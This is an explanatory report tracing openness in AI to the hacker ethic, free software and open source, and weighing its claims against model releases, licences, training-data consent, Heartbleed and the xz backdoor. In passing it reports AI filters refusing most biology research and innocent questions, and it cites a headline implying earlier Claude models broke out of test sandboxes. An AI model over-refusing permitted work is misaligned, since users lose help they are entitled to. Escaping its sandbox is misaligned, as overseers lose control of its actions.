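# Openness as an ideology in AI development: its techno-libertarian and open-source roots, its effect on model releases, and its critics

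## What can be open in an AI system, and what believers in openness claim

Openness in AI development is the practice of publishing the parts of an AI system so that outsiders can use, study, change and share them. The word also refers to a set of beliefs about why developers should do this. Both the practice and the beliefs come from software. In the 1950s, users of the first commercial computers could read the source code (the text that programmers write) of the programs they ran. Companies later began to keep that code to themselves, and in the 1980s the free software movement formed in response, arguing that everyone should be free to run, study, change and share software. The Open Source Initiative, founded in 1998, promotes much the same permissions under a name its supporters chose to reassure businesses. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) recounts this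 history and cautions that neither the practices nor the benefits of open source software transfer fully to AI.

People write an ordinary program line by line, but the core of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very long list of numbers called weights. A training program produces these weights by adjusting them little by little while the model predicts the next fragment of text, trillions of times over. Further rounds of training then shape the model into something that follows instructions. Someone with only the training code has instructions for making a model but not the model itself. The weights provide a working model, but no record of how it came to behave as it does.

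### The parts a developer can publish

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) breaks a model release into 17 parts, most of which fall under papers, code, training data, weights or evaluation results.

A paper or technical report describes what the developer did, but seldom in enough detail for others to repeat it. Inference code lets people run a finished model, and evaluation code lets them rerun the tests behind the developer's scores. Training code lets them repeat the training process, but without the original data it will produce a different model.

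Access to training data lets outsiders look for the causes of a model's behaviour. If a model gives bad medical answers, a researcher who has the data can check whether the right answers were ever in it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes its data along with its models, and says this has let independent researchers find unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge and reuse of human-written text in its models.

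Weights matter most in practice, because whoever has them can run the model without asking anyone. Researchers can keep a copy of open weights and rerun the same model indefinitely, while a company may change a model it hosts. This is partly why *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study that used language models to simulate survey respondents, compared a commercial model with a Korean open one. People with the weights can also modify the model, mostly by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data to change its behaviour. Some companies sell fine-tuning of models whose weights they keep, but those companies decide what to permit.

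Evaluation results show how well a model performs and how dangerous its developer thinks it is, and a company can publish them without releasing anything else. In the 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which measures disclosure more broadly, the five developers of downloadable models outscored the eight closed developers in every domain. Yet Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* describes DeepSeek and Meta, two of the best-known developers of downloadable models, as quite opaque. DeepSeek was also among ten companies that disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. Published weights let people see what a model does, but they leave out much of what people usually mean by transparency.

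Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so anyone who can send enough queries to a closed model can copy some of its abilities, even if its developer has published no part of it. Developers routinely distill their own models, but many forbid others to distill them.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service. A current example is Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offers it to all users, at $8 per million input tokens (the text fragments a customer sends in) and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic keeps the weights, so it controls the safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. Help Net Security's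 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's filters block requests to write software exploits, along with most biology research, and that a different Claude model answers instead. Organisations that want the same model with looser filters must apply. Anthropic can also change how much the filters block. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the version before it.

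Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the data and training code come with them. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and people can now run it on their own machines, fine-tune it or build products on it. But the weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary PC, and cloud providers and larger companies are likely to be the first to offer the model at scale, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. The licence also requires a business that sells access to language models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. The same article reports an accusation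 by Anthropic and US officials that Moonshot trained K3 by distilling Anthropic's closed model Fable 5.

A fully open model is released with the material used to make it. Ai2's OLMo series is the usual example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release of the whole "model flow", which includes the datasets for every stage of training, the code, the logs, and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Outsiders can trace a piece of the model's reasoning back to training data, or restart from a checkpoint and try something different. They can also rebuild the whole model, but this is expensive. Training the version with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding any failed experiments.

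| What the developer published | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Olmo 3 (fully open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account of methods | Little | 47-page technical report | Full report |
| Code | No | Three pieces of training infrastructure | Training, data-processing and evaluation code |
| Training data | No | No | Yes, for every stage |
| Weights | No | Yes, under a custom licence | Yes, with intermediate checkpoints |
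| Evaluation results | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Olmo 3 is small by current standards, but in September 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi released six fully open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. This makes it harder for sceptics to say that only modest models can be fully open. The institute's report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories. For the later stages of training, it offers pipelines that outsiders can use to regenerate the data. The largest K2-Horizon model came first or second on most tests of coding and of multi-step computer work when compared with four open-weight models from around the same time. At the other end of the scale, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes a family of tiny models, the smallest of which takes about a day to pretrain on a single machine with eight chips.

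White and colleagues distinguish completeness from openness, two things often both called "open". Completeness is how many parts a developer publishes, and openness, in their usage, is whether the licences let people use those parts as they wish. Their framework ranks releases by completeness but admits only those with unrestricted licences. By that test, Kimi K3 would seem to fall outside even the lowest class, despite how much Moonshot published. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that DeepSeek R1, an earlier Chinese open-weight model, did qualify for that class. A separate dispute concerns what counts as "open-source AI", chiefly whether a developer must publish the training data itself.

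### Four claims about openness

People defend open AI in many ways, but most of their arguments rest on one or more of these claims:

- Access to information is a right, and code and weights are information.
- Openness builds better and safer technology, because more people can inspect, test and improve it.
- The state should not decide who may have a technology.
- Openness spreads power that would otherwise collect in a few hands.

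Several traditions combine these claims in different ways. Free software is mainly a doctrine about users' rights, coupled with a strong suspicion of corporate power. Open source grants nearly the same permissions, but its supporters defend them mainly as a better way to build software, for profit or otherwise. Open science is the practice of publishing papers, data and code so that others can check, reproduce and extend research. Techno-libertarianism is the view that digital technology should develop with little or no state control. Strictly, it does not require anyone to publish anything, so a techno-libertarian can defend a company's freedom to keep its weights secret as readily as its freedom to give them away.

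So a person can hold one claim and reject another, and many do. A free software advocate may grant that a closed program works better and still refuse to use it. Ai2 argues in *Open by design* (2026) that reproducible experiments drive scientific progress, and it pursues that aim with $152 million from Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, relies on the claim about power. The American Conservative's *Zuckerberg Unveils New Open Source AI Called ‘Muse Glimmer’* reports his warning that if labs building AI for companies and governments take the lead, institutions will gain at the expense of individuals. He also opposed a US ban on Chinese models, so he combines the claim about power with the one about the state, as did the roughly fifty companies that signed a letter against sweeping restrictions in July 2026.

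At a workshop on openness in AI run by Smith and colleagues, people who favoured openness wanted opposite things from the state. Seventy-five people from universities, companies, charities and governments registered. Some groups wanted the law to force companies to open their models, and one wrote that openness "is not voluntary; it is compulsory". Others asked for a safe harbour, which would legally protect developers who release open models. The workshop is decent evidence that these combinations of views exist, but the participants were mostly American and more than half were academics, so it is poor evidence of how common they are.

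Using open models also doesn't show that someone believes in openness. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that open-weight models made up 59.3% of model choices in research papers that used several families of language model. But the growth in their use was concentrated in Chinese models, above all Alibaba's Qwen, and the paper warns against reading it as a general movement towards open science. Some of those researchers may just have wanted a good model they could download.

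This report uses "ideology" in a descriptive sense found in social science, to mean a connected set of beliefs about how things are and ought to be, which a group shares and acts on. The word is often used to accuse people of holding false beliefs that serve somebody's interests, but the descriptive sense leaves open whether the beliefs are true. It fits here because the claims for openness support each other. A defender who is losing an argument about whether open models are safer can appeal instead to the right to information, or to the spread of power if the listener doubts that right. This makes the whole position hard to dislodge, which is a good reason to examine the claims one at a time.

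### Openness as an end and as a means

Some people think openness is good in itself, while others value it for its effects, such as safer software or a fairer distribution of power. Smith and colleagues found both attitudes in the contributions to their workshop. The claim that people have a right to information reflects the first attitude, and the claims about quality and power reflect the second. The claim about the state can reflect either, since one person may object to state control on principle and another may only expect officials to exercise it badly.

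Each attitude needs its own rebuttal. Evidence that criminals use downloadable models does not refute a right of access, any more than the existence of libel refutes free speech. A critic has to argue that the right has limits that exclude these cases, or that it never covered this kind of object, for instance because a right to read does not extend to a file that can write working exploits. Against openness as a means, a critic can use evidence directly, by showing that openness fails to bring the promised result or that a more restricted arrangement brings it with fewer drawbacks.

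People do not always separate openness as an end from openness as a means. One workshop group wrote "open = inclusive... open = unbiased", which turns a prediction about the effects of openness into a definition that no evidence could disprove. Smith and colleagues' classification also looks a little too neat. They link safe harbours with openness as an end, and liability for harm with openness as a means. But a person could want a safe harbour because fear of lawsuits would stop useful releases, which is an argument about consequences. Some participants did worry that heavier expectations would discourage contributors.

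Arguments from consequences usually have several steps, which can be separated using work by Paris and colleagues. They examined definitions of 98 concepts of openness, from open access to open surgery, that they had drawn from a collection of 224,123 article records. The definitions refer to properties of the open thing, actions it allows, or effects people want from it. The argument that open weights spread power uses all three. It holds that anyone can download the model, so anyone can run and change it, and power therefore spreads. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but running it requires a server with many chips, so the effect on power depends on who has one.

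## The claim that information should be free

The belief that people have a right to information, and that computer code counts as information, took hold among student programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1950s. They had free access to the TX-0, a computer no longer needed for its original military purpose, and many spent their nights on it. They called themselves hackers, which then meant people who programmed for the love of it, not people who broke into computers. Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab with John McCarthy, hired several of them to write its software. This part of the case for openness is therefore nearly as old as AI research and developed partly in the same place.

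### The hacker ethic

The journalist Steven Levy described these programmers in *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984). He boiled their beliefs down to six principles:

- Access to computers, and to anything else that teaches people how the world works, should have no limits.
- All information should be free.
- People should mistrust authority and promote decentralisation.
- Skill at hacking is what counts about a hacker, whatever their degrees, age, race or position.
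- People can make art and beauty on a computer.
- Computers can improve people's lives.

Nobody at MIT had written these principles down. By Levy's account, the hackers agreed on them silently, so the list is his reconstruction, made some 25 years later.

Levy explains free information mostly in practical terms. The TX-0 came with almost no software, so the hackers wrote their own tools and kept them in a drawer by the console, where anyone could take one and improve it. Nobody had to write the same program twice. Levy also argues, more loosely, that a computer works only if information flows easily between its parts, and that hackers thought any system would benefit from the same easy flow. The practical argument is stronger because it is clear who benefited and how.

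The hackers were less careful about other people's property. When their model railway club needed electronic parts, a few members would wait until dark and take them from MIT's stores. Levy, who is fond of the hackers, calls their refusal to see this as stealing "a willful blindness". Unlike copying information, taking a part leaves someone else without it.

The hackers also relied on other people's money. The historian Thomas Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM (2021) that the government had paid for the TX-0 and that the Department of Defense funded everything the AI Lab did. When protesters gathered outside in the late 1960s to oppose the role of computing in the Vietnam War, the hackers kept working behind steel barricades and electronic locks. Information was free inside the lab, but for people whom others had admitted and funded. This doesn't refute the principle, but anyone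 who wants to apply it elsewhere has to ask who will pay.

### Stewart Brand's two halves

In November 1984 Levy chaired a session on the hacker ethic at the first Hackers Conference, in California. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, complained about companies that decide not to sell a good program they own but won't let anyone else have it. Stewart Brand, one of the organisers, replied that information "wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable", but that it also wants to be free, because the cost of getting it out keeps falling. Wozniak answered, "Information should be free but your time should not." Levy tells the story in *“Hackers” and “Information Wants to Be Free”*, where Brand confirms that he was riffing on the line in Levy's book.

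People mostly quote the half of Brand's remark that says information wants to be free, and by 1997 a writer in *Wired* was calling that idea the dominant ethic of the digital community. Levy's principle is about what people ought to do, but Brand's full remark describes two economic pressures and implies no duty to publish. Cheap copying pushes the price of information towards zero, while its value to the right person pushes the price up. Brand kept both halves in the later versions he collects in the Long Now Foundation's *The history of “information wants to be free”*, and he thought new technology was making the tension worse.

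AI models fit his description well. Anyone can copy Kimi K3's weights for the price of the bandwidth and storage, while Anthropic charges for every use of Claude Fable 5.2. Richard Stallman, a programmer from MIT's AI Lab who was in the room when Brand spoke, has given a reason why the free copy *ought* to win.

### GNU, the four freedoms and copyleft

In *The GNU Project*, Stallman recalls joining the lab in 1971 and finding a community where anyone could ask to see a program's source code and reuse parts of it. The community collapsed in the early 1980s, when the company Symbolics hired away nearly all the hackers in 1981 and the lab's administrators chose a commercial operating system for their new computer the following year. Restrictions on a printer's software also affected Stallman personally. The lab's programmers had modified an older printer to notify users of paper jams, but Xerox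 then gave them a faster model with software they couldn't change, and jams often went unfixed for an hour. When Stallman asked for the source code, someone who had it refused to share it because of a nondisclosure agreement.

In January 1984 Stallman resigned from MIT so that it could not claim to own his work, and began writing a complete operating system that people could share. The system imitated Unix, which was proprietary, and he called it GNU, short for "GNU's Not Unix". In *The GNU Manifesto* (1985), he argues that the golden rule requires him to share a program he likes with other people who like it, and accuses software sellers of trying to divide users and conquer them. The same year he set up the Free Software Foundation, a charity, to pay for the work.

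The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* sets out the four freedoms that a program's users must have:

- Freedom 0: to run the program for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study it and change it.
- Freedom 2: to pass on copies.
- Freedom 3: to pass on modified versions.

Freedom 1, to study and change a program, and freedom 3, to distribute modified versions, require access to the source code. Free software doesn't have to be free of charge, and Stallman himself sold tapes of Emacs, his free text editor, for $150.

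He also needed a way to stop companies from taking a free program and closing it. This had happened to the X Window System, which MIT released under a licence with few conditions. Computer makers added it to their own versions of Unix and shipped it without source code, so most people who used X had none of the freedoms that MIT had granted. Stallman's remedy, copyleft, turns copyright against its usual purpose:

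1. The author keeps the copyright. By default, nobody else may copy, change or distribute the program.
2. The author then gives everyone permission, through a licence, to do all of these things.
3. The permission has a condition. Anyone who distributes the program, or another program derived from it, must use the same licence and provide the source code.
4. A company that ships a closed version breaks the condition and so has no permission. It is now infringing copyright, and the author can sue.

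Copyleft requires the author to keep the copyright, because without it the author would have nothing to enforce. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* says the GNU C++ compiler exists because of copyleft. Employers who wanted to sell their programmers' improvements had to either release them as free software or throw them away, and usually released them.

Copyleft requirements usually apply only when a program is distributed, so a company can run a modified version on its own servers without sharing its changes. The GNU Project wrote a separate licence, the Affero GPL, to cover that case. Copyleft also depends on copyright, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, since a training program rather than a person produces the numbers.

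### Stallman's argument, tested on software and on weights

The moral case for all this is spread over several essays. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Copying a program takes nothing from its owner.
2. Restricting a program harms its users.
3. Restriction also divides users from one another.
4. Users matter as much as owners do.
5. So it is wrong to withhold a program from people who want to use, share or change it.

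In *Why Software Should Not Have Owners* (1994), Stallman argues that copying his program is different from taking his spaghetti, because he still has the program afterward. He concedes that an owner loses money when the copier would otherwise have paid, but he thinks most wouldn't have, though he gives no figures. Even if he's right, sales also pay for the next program. Stallman answers that toll booths on every corner would raise money for roads but make them worse to drive on, so it's better to raise the money another way. For software he suggests support contracts, custom work, donations and even a tax on computers, and he accepts that programmers would earn less. His view has largely held up for software. Haigh notes that by the early 2000s free software was overtaking commercial rivals in web servers, browsers and databases.

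Copying weights takes nothing from the developer either, but paying for a model's development is harder than paying for software. Stallman could count on people who program for fun, and he points out that many of the best programmers worked at the AI Lab for much less than they could have earned elsewhere. A model like Olmo 3 also needs chips, which enthusiasm can't supply. Ai2's backing from Nvidia and the National Science Foundation shows that donors will fund some open models, much as the public funds free roads. But this makes open models dependent on a few big funders, which a volunteer writing a text editor didn't need.

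In *Why Software Should Be Free* (1991), Stallman argues that restricting a program does three kinds of harm: fewer people use it, users can't adapt or fix it, and other developers can't learn from it. He describes a friend who spent six months writing a program for a bank, even though a similar one was already on sale. The bank would have paid for the existing program's source code, but the seller kept it secret. Users of closed models have comparable complaints. For example, a biologist whose innocent question triggers Fable 5.2's filters can't adjust them.

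Publishing the weights solves only part of this. Stallman prints a short program twice, as source code and in the form the computer runs, a row of long numbers that even a good programmer couldn't easily change. A file of weights looks more like the row of numbers. The comparison isn't exact, because people can change weights by fine-tuning, but they can't read them to find out why the model behaves as it does. In slides presented at FOSDEM, a conference for free and open source developers, the Free Software Foundation acknowledges that the non-software parts of machine learning have no equivalent of source code, and asks for free training data so that users can retrain a system from scratch. FOSS Force quotes the foundation's view that a machine learning application isn't free unless all its training data is. By that standard Kimi K3 fails and Olmo 3 comes much closer.

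Stallman also makes an exception. His argument assumes that the program is a good thing to have, and he says in a footnote that most of his reasoning doesn't apply to a harmful one, such as Lotus Marketplace, a database of personal information that its makers withdrew after a public outcry. Even then he sees no case for owners, since an owner would make a harmful program scarcer without getting rid of it. That was a fair point about software on disks, but a company that hosts a model can let millions of people use it while blocking particular requests, which a software publisher in 1991 could not do. Whether the exception covers some model weights depends on how dangerous they are, and that can't be settled by appealing to a right to information.

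Stallman's argument that closed software is wrong depends on his claim that restriction divides people. He grants that a program people will pay for probably does some net good, even if it's closed. If waste were the only harm, closed software would be second best, and it would be odd to call it wrong. He calls it wrong because the buyer signs a promise not to give the neighbours a copy, and because he thinks people who make such promises come to care less about helping others. He offers no evidence for this beyond his own observation.

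Stallman's objection that users must promise not to share software with their neighbours mostly does not apply to hosted models. Fable 5.2's customers never have a copy to share, and their neighbours can open their own accounts. The closest equivalent to that promise is the ban many companies place on distilling their models. Otherwise, the remaining harm is dependence on the company, which is real but different from having to refuse a neighbour.

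Stallman admits that he can't prove users matter as much as owners, and says his essay is irrelevant to people who disagree. He does argue that authors have no natural right to control their work, since the US Constitution permits copyright only as a way to promote progress. But he considers only users and owners, and says that running a program affects the user directly and its author only indirectly. That is true of a text editor. With a model, however, someone can harm a third person, for example through fraud, and a developer can build the model from the work of thousands of other people. The two main objections to free information concern these two groups.

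### Freedom to run a program for any purpose

Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, includes harmful purposes. The GNU Project says explicitly that the user's purpose matters, not the developer's. The user might be a student, an army, or a company that mistreats its workers. In 2019, when programmers were protesting against US immigration enforcement's use of open source tools, the developer Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License, which forbids using a program to violate human rights. Supporters of such licences call their movement ethical source.

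AI developers adopted a similar idea in Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. The versions for openly published models are called OpenRAIL, and the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion were both released under licences from this family in 2022. These licences let anyone use, modify and share the model without charge, but forbid certain uses, such as exploiting minors. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must pass on the prohibitions too. The mechanism comes from copyleft, which uses it to preserve users' freedoms. Paris and colleagues describe OpenRAIL as keeping many of the desirable properties of openness, but it can't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which requires freedom to use a system for any purpose.

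Stallman, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* (2012), made the case against such licences before anyone applied them to these models. He argues that a clause against torture would be useless, because licences depend on the courts and a state that tortures people will find a legal excuse. A clause against fraud adds nothing where fraud is already a crime. People also disagree about which activities to forbid. The animal rights group PETA proposed a licence that would forbid causing pain to animals with a spine, whereas Stallman supports medical experiments on animals. An operating system contains hundreds of programs, and if each had its own prohibitions, users would have to check every licence before starting a task. He expects most users would go back to closed software. He also thinks developers shouldn't have this power, any more than a pen maker should decide what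 people write.

The Free Software Foundation applied the same reasoning to AI in a 2026 statement, quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict…*. The foundation objected that Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) also keep people from using programs for the common good, and recommended strong copyleft and public support for free tools instead.

Stallman is mostly right about enforcement, and the case may be stronger for models than for programs. People who make illegal images are unlikely to stop because of a licence. If copyright doesn't cover weights, the developer has to rely on contract law, and someone who got the file from a stranger may never have agreed to a contract. But use restrictions probably do influence a hospital or an insurer that employs lawyers. The worry about hundreds of clashing licences also applies less to a model, because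 a model is usually one large component.

The pen is a poor comparison because a model, unlike a pen, can write a threatening letter or a piece of malware for someone who couldn't have written it alone. Stallman does allow developers to choose which functions to build, which seems to include training a model to refuse harmful requests. But the GNU Project's definition of free software accepts a program that rejects certain inputs because users are free to remove the code responsible. Under that definition, anyone must be allowed to remove a free model's refusals. Stallman has good reasons to reject use-restricted licences, but they don't address the danger that prompted those licences.

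### Whose information is it?

Free software depends on authors choosing to share their own work, as Stallman did with Emacs, and copyleft binds only people who want to reuse that work. Developers build most large models from enormous quantities of text and pictures, usually collected without asking the people who made them. If all information should be free, those people seem to have no complaint, because they still have their work after it is copied.

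Artists and writers reply that they can still lose their living. In January 2023 three illustrators, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, over training on artists' pictures. They still have their pictures, but a client who would have hired an illustrator may now generate something similar. Stallman concedes that an owner loses when the copier would otherwise have paid. He thinks this is uncommon when people copy programs for themselves, but it's much more likely when the copies go into a product that competes for the same customers. In June 2025 Vince Chhabria, a US federal judge, ruled for Meta in a suit brought by a group of authors over its training data. He found their evidence too weak, but wrote that training on copyrighted books could often be unlawful because it could flood the market with competing works.

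Some communities care more about controlling their information than about being paid for it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has built speech recognition tools from recordings of Māori speakers. It regards itself as the guardian of those recordings and has refused to hand them over to outside technology companies. The CARE Principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, state more generally that Indigenous peoples should control data about themselves and benefit from it. Stallman holds that refusing to share breaks up a community, but Te Hiku's refusal protects something a community holds in common, and outsiders who copy it anyway do the damage.

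The balance of power is also different. Stallman was defending users against software companies that had power over them. When a rich AI developer copies an illustrator's drawings, the developer is the user, so treating users' interests as equal to authors' no longer protects the weaker side.

Defenders of free use point out that copyright has never covered facts, ideas or styles, and that people learn from published work without asking permission. They add that if developers needed consent for every page, only the richest companies could afford to train large models. These are serious arguments about how far the law should go, but they barely address the objections of a community that never meant its recordings for general use.

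Stallman claims less than Levy's hackers did. His argument is about programs, and the GNU Project extends it to manuals, reference books and other works of practical use. In the *Manifesto* he says that copyright did little harm when it applied to printed books, and that programs differ from books because people use them rather than read and enjoy them. People who quote him to justify copying novels or drawings for AI training are applying his argument to works it doesn't cover.

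People who believe in openness also disagree about consent. The Free Software Foundation's demand for free training data suits code whose authors chose a free licence, but publishing the illustrators' drawings or the Māori recordings for anyone to copy would repeat the original offence on a larger scale. Paris and colleagues report that critics of the Open Source Initiative's definition object that it doesn't require open data, but such a rule would exclude models whose developers have no right to republish their training data. Secrecy doesn't help the people who made the material either, because an illustrator can search a published dataset for her own drawings but may have to sue to find out what went into a closed model.

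## The claim that open source builds better and safer technology

Stallman thought closed software was wrong even when it worked well. In the late 1990s, other programmers began to defend shared code with the testable claim that a program improves faster and ends up with fewer faults when anyone can read its source code. Companies that publish AI models often rely on this claim today.

### Many eyes

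Eric Raymond, an American programmer and early contributor to GNU, presented the argument at a Linux conference in May 1997. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997) describes two ways to build software. Cathedral builders work in a small group, debug in private and release a new version about every six months. Bazaar developers constantly publish unfinished versions and accept help from anyone. Raymond's model for the bazaar was Linux, an operating system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware), which Linus Torvalds sometimes re-released more than once a day. Raymond originally identified the cathedral builders as the Free Software Foundation and its imitators, and later changed this to most of the commercial world.

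Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and named the rule Linus's Law. He meant that if enough people test a program and work on it, someone will soon identify almost any fault, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds pointed out that the person who finds a fault is usually not the one who sees how to fix it, and that finding it is harder.

Raymond later gave two reasons why the rule should work. People who can see the code can point to a line in it, while others report symptoms and often leave out what the developer needs to reproduce the problem. A subtle fault may also cause several symptoms, some much easier to trace than others. One programmer may waste weeks on a symptom that is hard to trace, but if fifty people each start from the symptom they happened to meet, one of them will probably have an easy one.

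Large groups are hard to coordinate because N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. A team of 100 has 4,950 pairs who may need to talk to each other. Raymond argued that testers barely need to communicate with one another. They send their reports to a core of one to three developers, and only those developers bear the full burden of coordination.

Raymond tried the method on fetchmail, a program for collecting email. He released a new version at least every ten days, gathered nearly 300 testers and got good bug reports, often with fixes attached. One user gave him the program's most important design idea. This is encouraging, but it's one small program, run by a man who hoped the method would succeed, with no closed rival for comparison. Raymond also argued that if the rule were false, Linux should have collapsed under its undiscovered faults, given how many people had worked on it. That doesn't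 follow, because some faults don't cause a collapse. Users run into bugs that get in their way, but they may not notice a security hole until an intruder uses it.

### A name for business

In early 1998 Netscape, whose web browser was losing ground to Microsoft's, announced that it would publish the browser's source code. On 3 February a group of Linux and free software supporters met in Palo Alto to discuss how to use the publicity. According to the Open Source Initiative (2006), they hoped to persuade other companies with the practical reasons that had convinced Netscape, and wanted a name without the philosophy and politics of "free software". Christine Peterson, who ran the Foresight Institute, a think tank, suggested "open source". Her *How I coined the term 'open source'* gives a milder reason for the new name, which is that newcomers thought "free" referred to price.

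Six days after the meeting, Raymond changed "free software" to "open source" in his essay. Later that month he and Bruce Perens founded the Open Source Initiative. Its Open Source Definition, a list of conditions that a licence must meet, came almost directly from guidelines that Perens had drafted for Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain.

In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman objects that the term "open source" drops the question of freedom. He predicts that if a company writes a closed program that works better than the open one, a pure open source enthusiast will be surprised and ask for a copy. He also argues that reliability is good for users only if the program serves their interests. His example is software that restricts what people can do with films and music. If outside programmers made it more reliable, its users would be worse off.

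His point about enthusiasts matters more for AI than it did for web servers, where free programs eventually came to dominate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that open-weight models have consistently been 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. For now, anyone who wants openness only because it produces better technology has a good reason to pay for a closed model.

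### Heartbleed, 2014

OpenSSL is a free library of code that web servers use to encrypt connections. On 31 December 2011 its developers added a feature called heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The new code did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever was next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or secret keys.

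A German graduate student, an unpaid volunteer, introduced the Heartbleed bug into OpenSSL, and a British consultant approved the update. Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, adds that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free and that nobody took the time to review the code after its release. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and OpenSSL announced it with a fix on 7 April. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimate that 24–55% of popular websites with encrypted connections were vulnerable at first.

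Durumeric and colleagues call the bug simple and think a code review would probably have caught it. Raymond's rule assumes that everyone who may look at the code does look. "The eyeballs weren't really looking," said Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation, according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*. The foundation set up a programme to support neglected projects. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote in *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014) that the notion that open source software is inherently more secure "needs to be squashed".

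Defenders of the rule can point out that a Finnish company, Codenomicon, found the same flaw independently less than two weeks after Mehta did, and that all of the 500 most popular sites had fixed it within 48 hours of the announcement. The security expert Dan Geer, whom Schneier (2014) quotes in *Dan Geer on Heartbleed and Software Monocultures*, said that nobody would have known about Heartbleed if OpenSSL had been closed source. That claim is too strong, since outsiders also find flaws in closed programs, but being able to read the code makes flaws easier to find.

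Repairs were also slow, despite the publicity. Almost two months after the announcement, 3% of encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable, and patching rose by 47% when Durumeric and colleagues wrote to the operators. The researchers found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw before the announcement, but afterwards they recorded attempts from almost 700 sources, the first within a day.

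### The xz backdoor, 2024

Heartbleed was an accident, but ten years later someone took advantage of an open project's need for help to plant a backdoor, a secret way in. The project was xz, a file compression tool that Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the attack back to October 2021, when a person using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small, harmless improvements. In 2022 other people, probably invented, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to hand over control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly.

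Jia Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024 and released it the next day. Several versions of Linux load part of xz into the program that handles remote logins, so the attacker could have run any command on those machines without logging in. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz.

Anyone could read xz's code, but reading it would not have helped much in finding the backdoor. Jia Tan put the malicious code in compressed test files, which the project's notes had long described as having no better source code than the files themselves. One piece needed to activate it was only in the packaged release, not in the public repository where people would normally read the code. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) found that only eight of Jia Tan's commits contained malicious code, while most of the rest looked like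 ordinary good work.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz and published his findings on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). By then, the backdoored versions had mostly reached only pre-release systems.

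Freund behaved much like Raymond's ideal tester. He noticed an odd symptom and could trace it to its cause because he could run and take apart every piece on his own machine. But if the backdoor had run faster, he might never have looked. Backdoors can also go unnoticed in closed software. In 2020 attackers slipped one into Orion, a network management product from SolarWinds, and customers ran it for months before a security company noticed. These cases don't show whether open or closed software has more undiscovered security holes, because nobody can count those.

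### From source code to weights

In July 2026 Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories include Meta, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, applied Raymond's argument to AI. It argued that open source had shown transparency "can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed about access, competition and customers' control, but did not include safety among his points of agreement. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells more chips if more organisations run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

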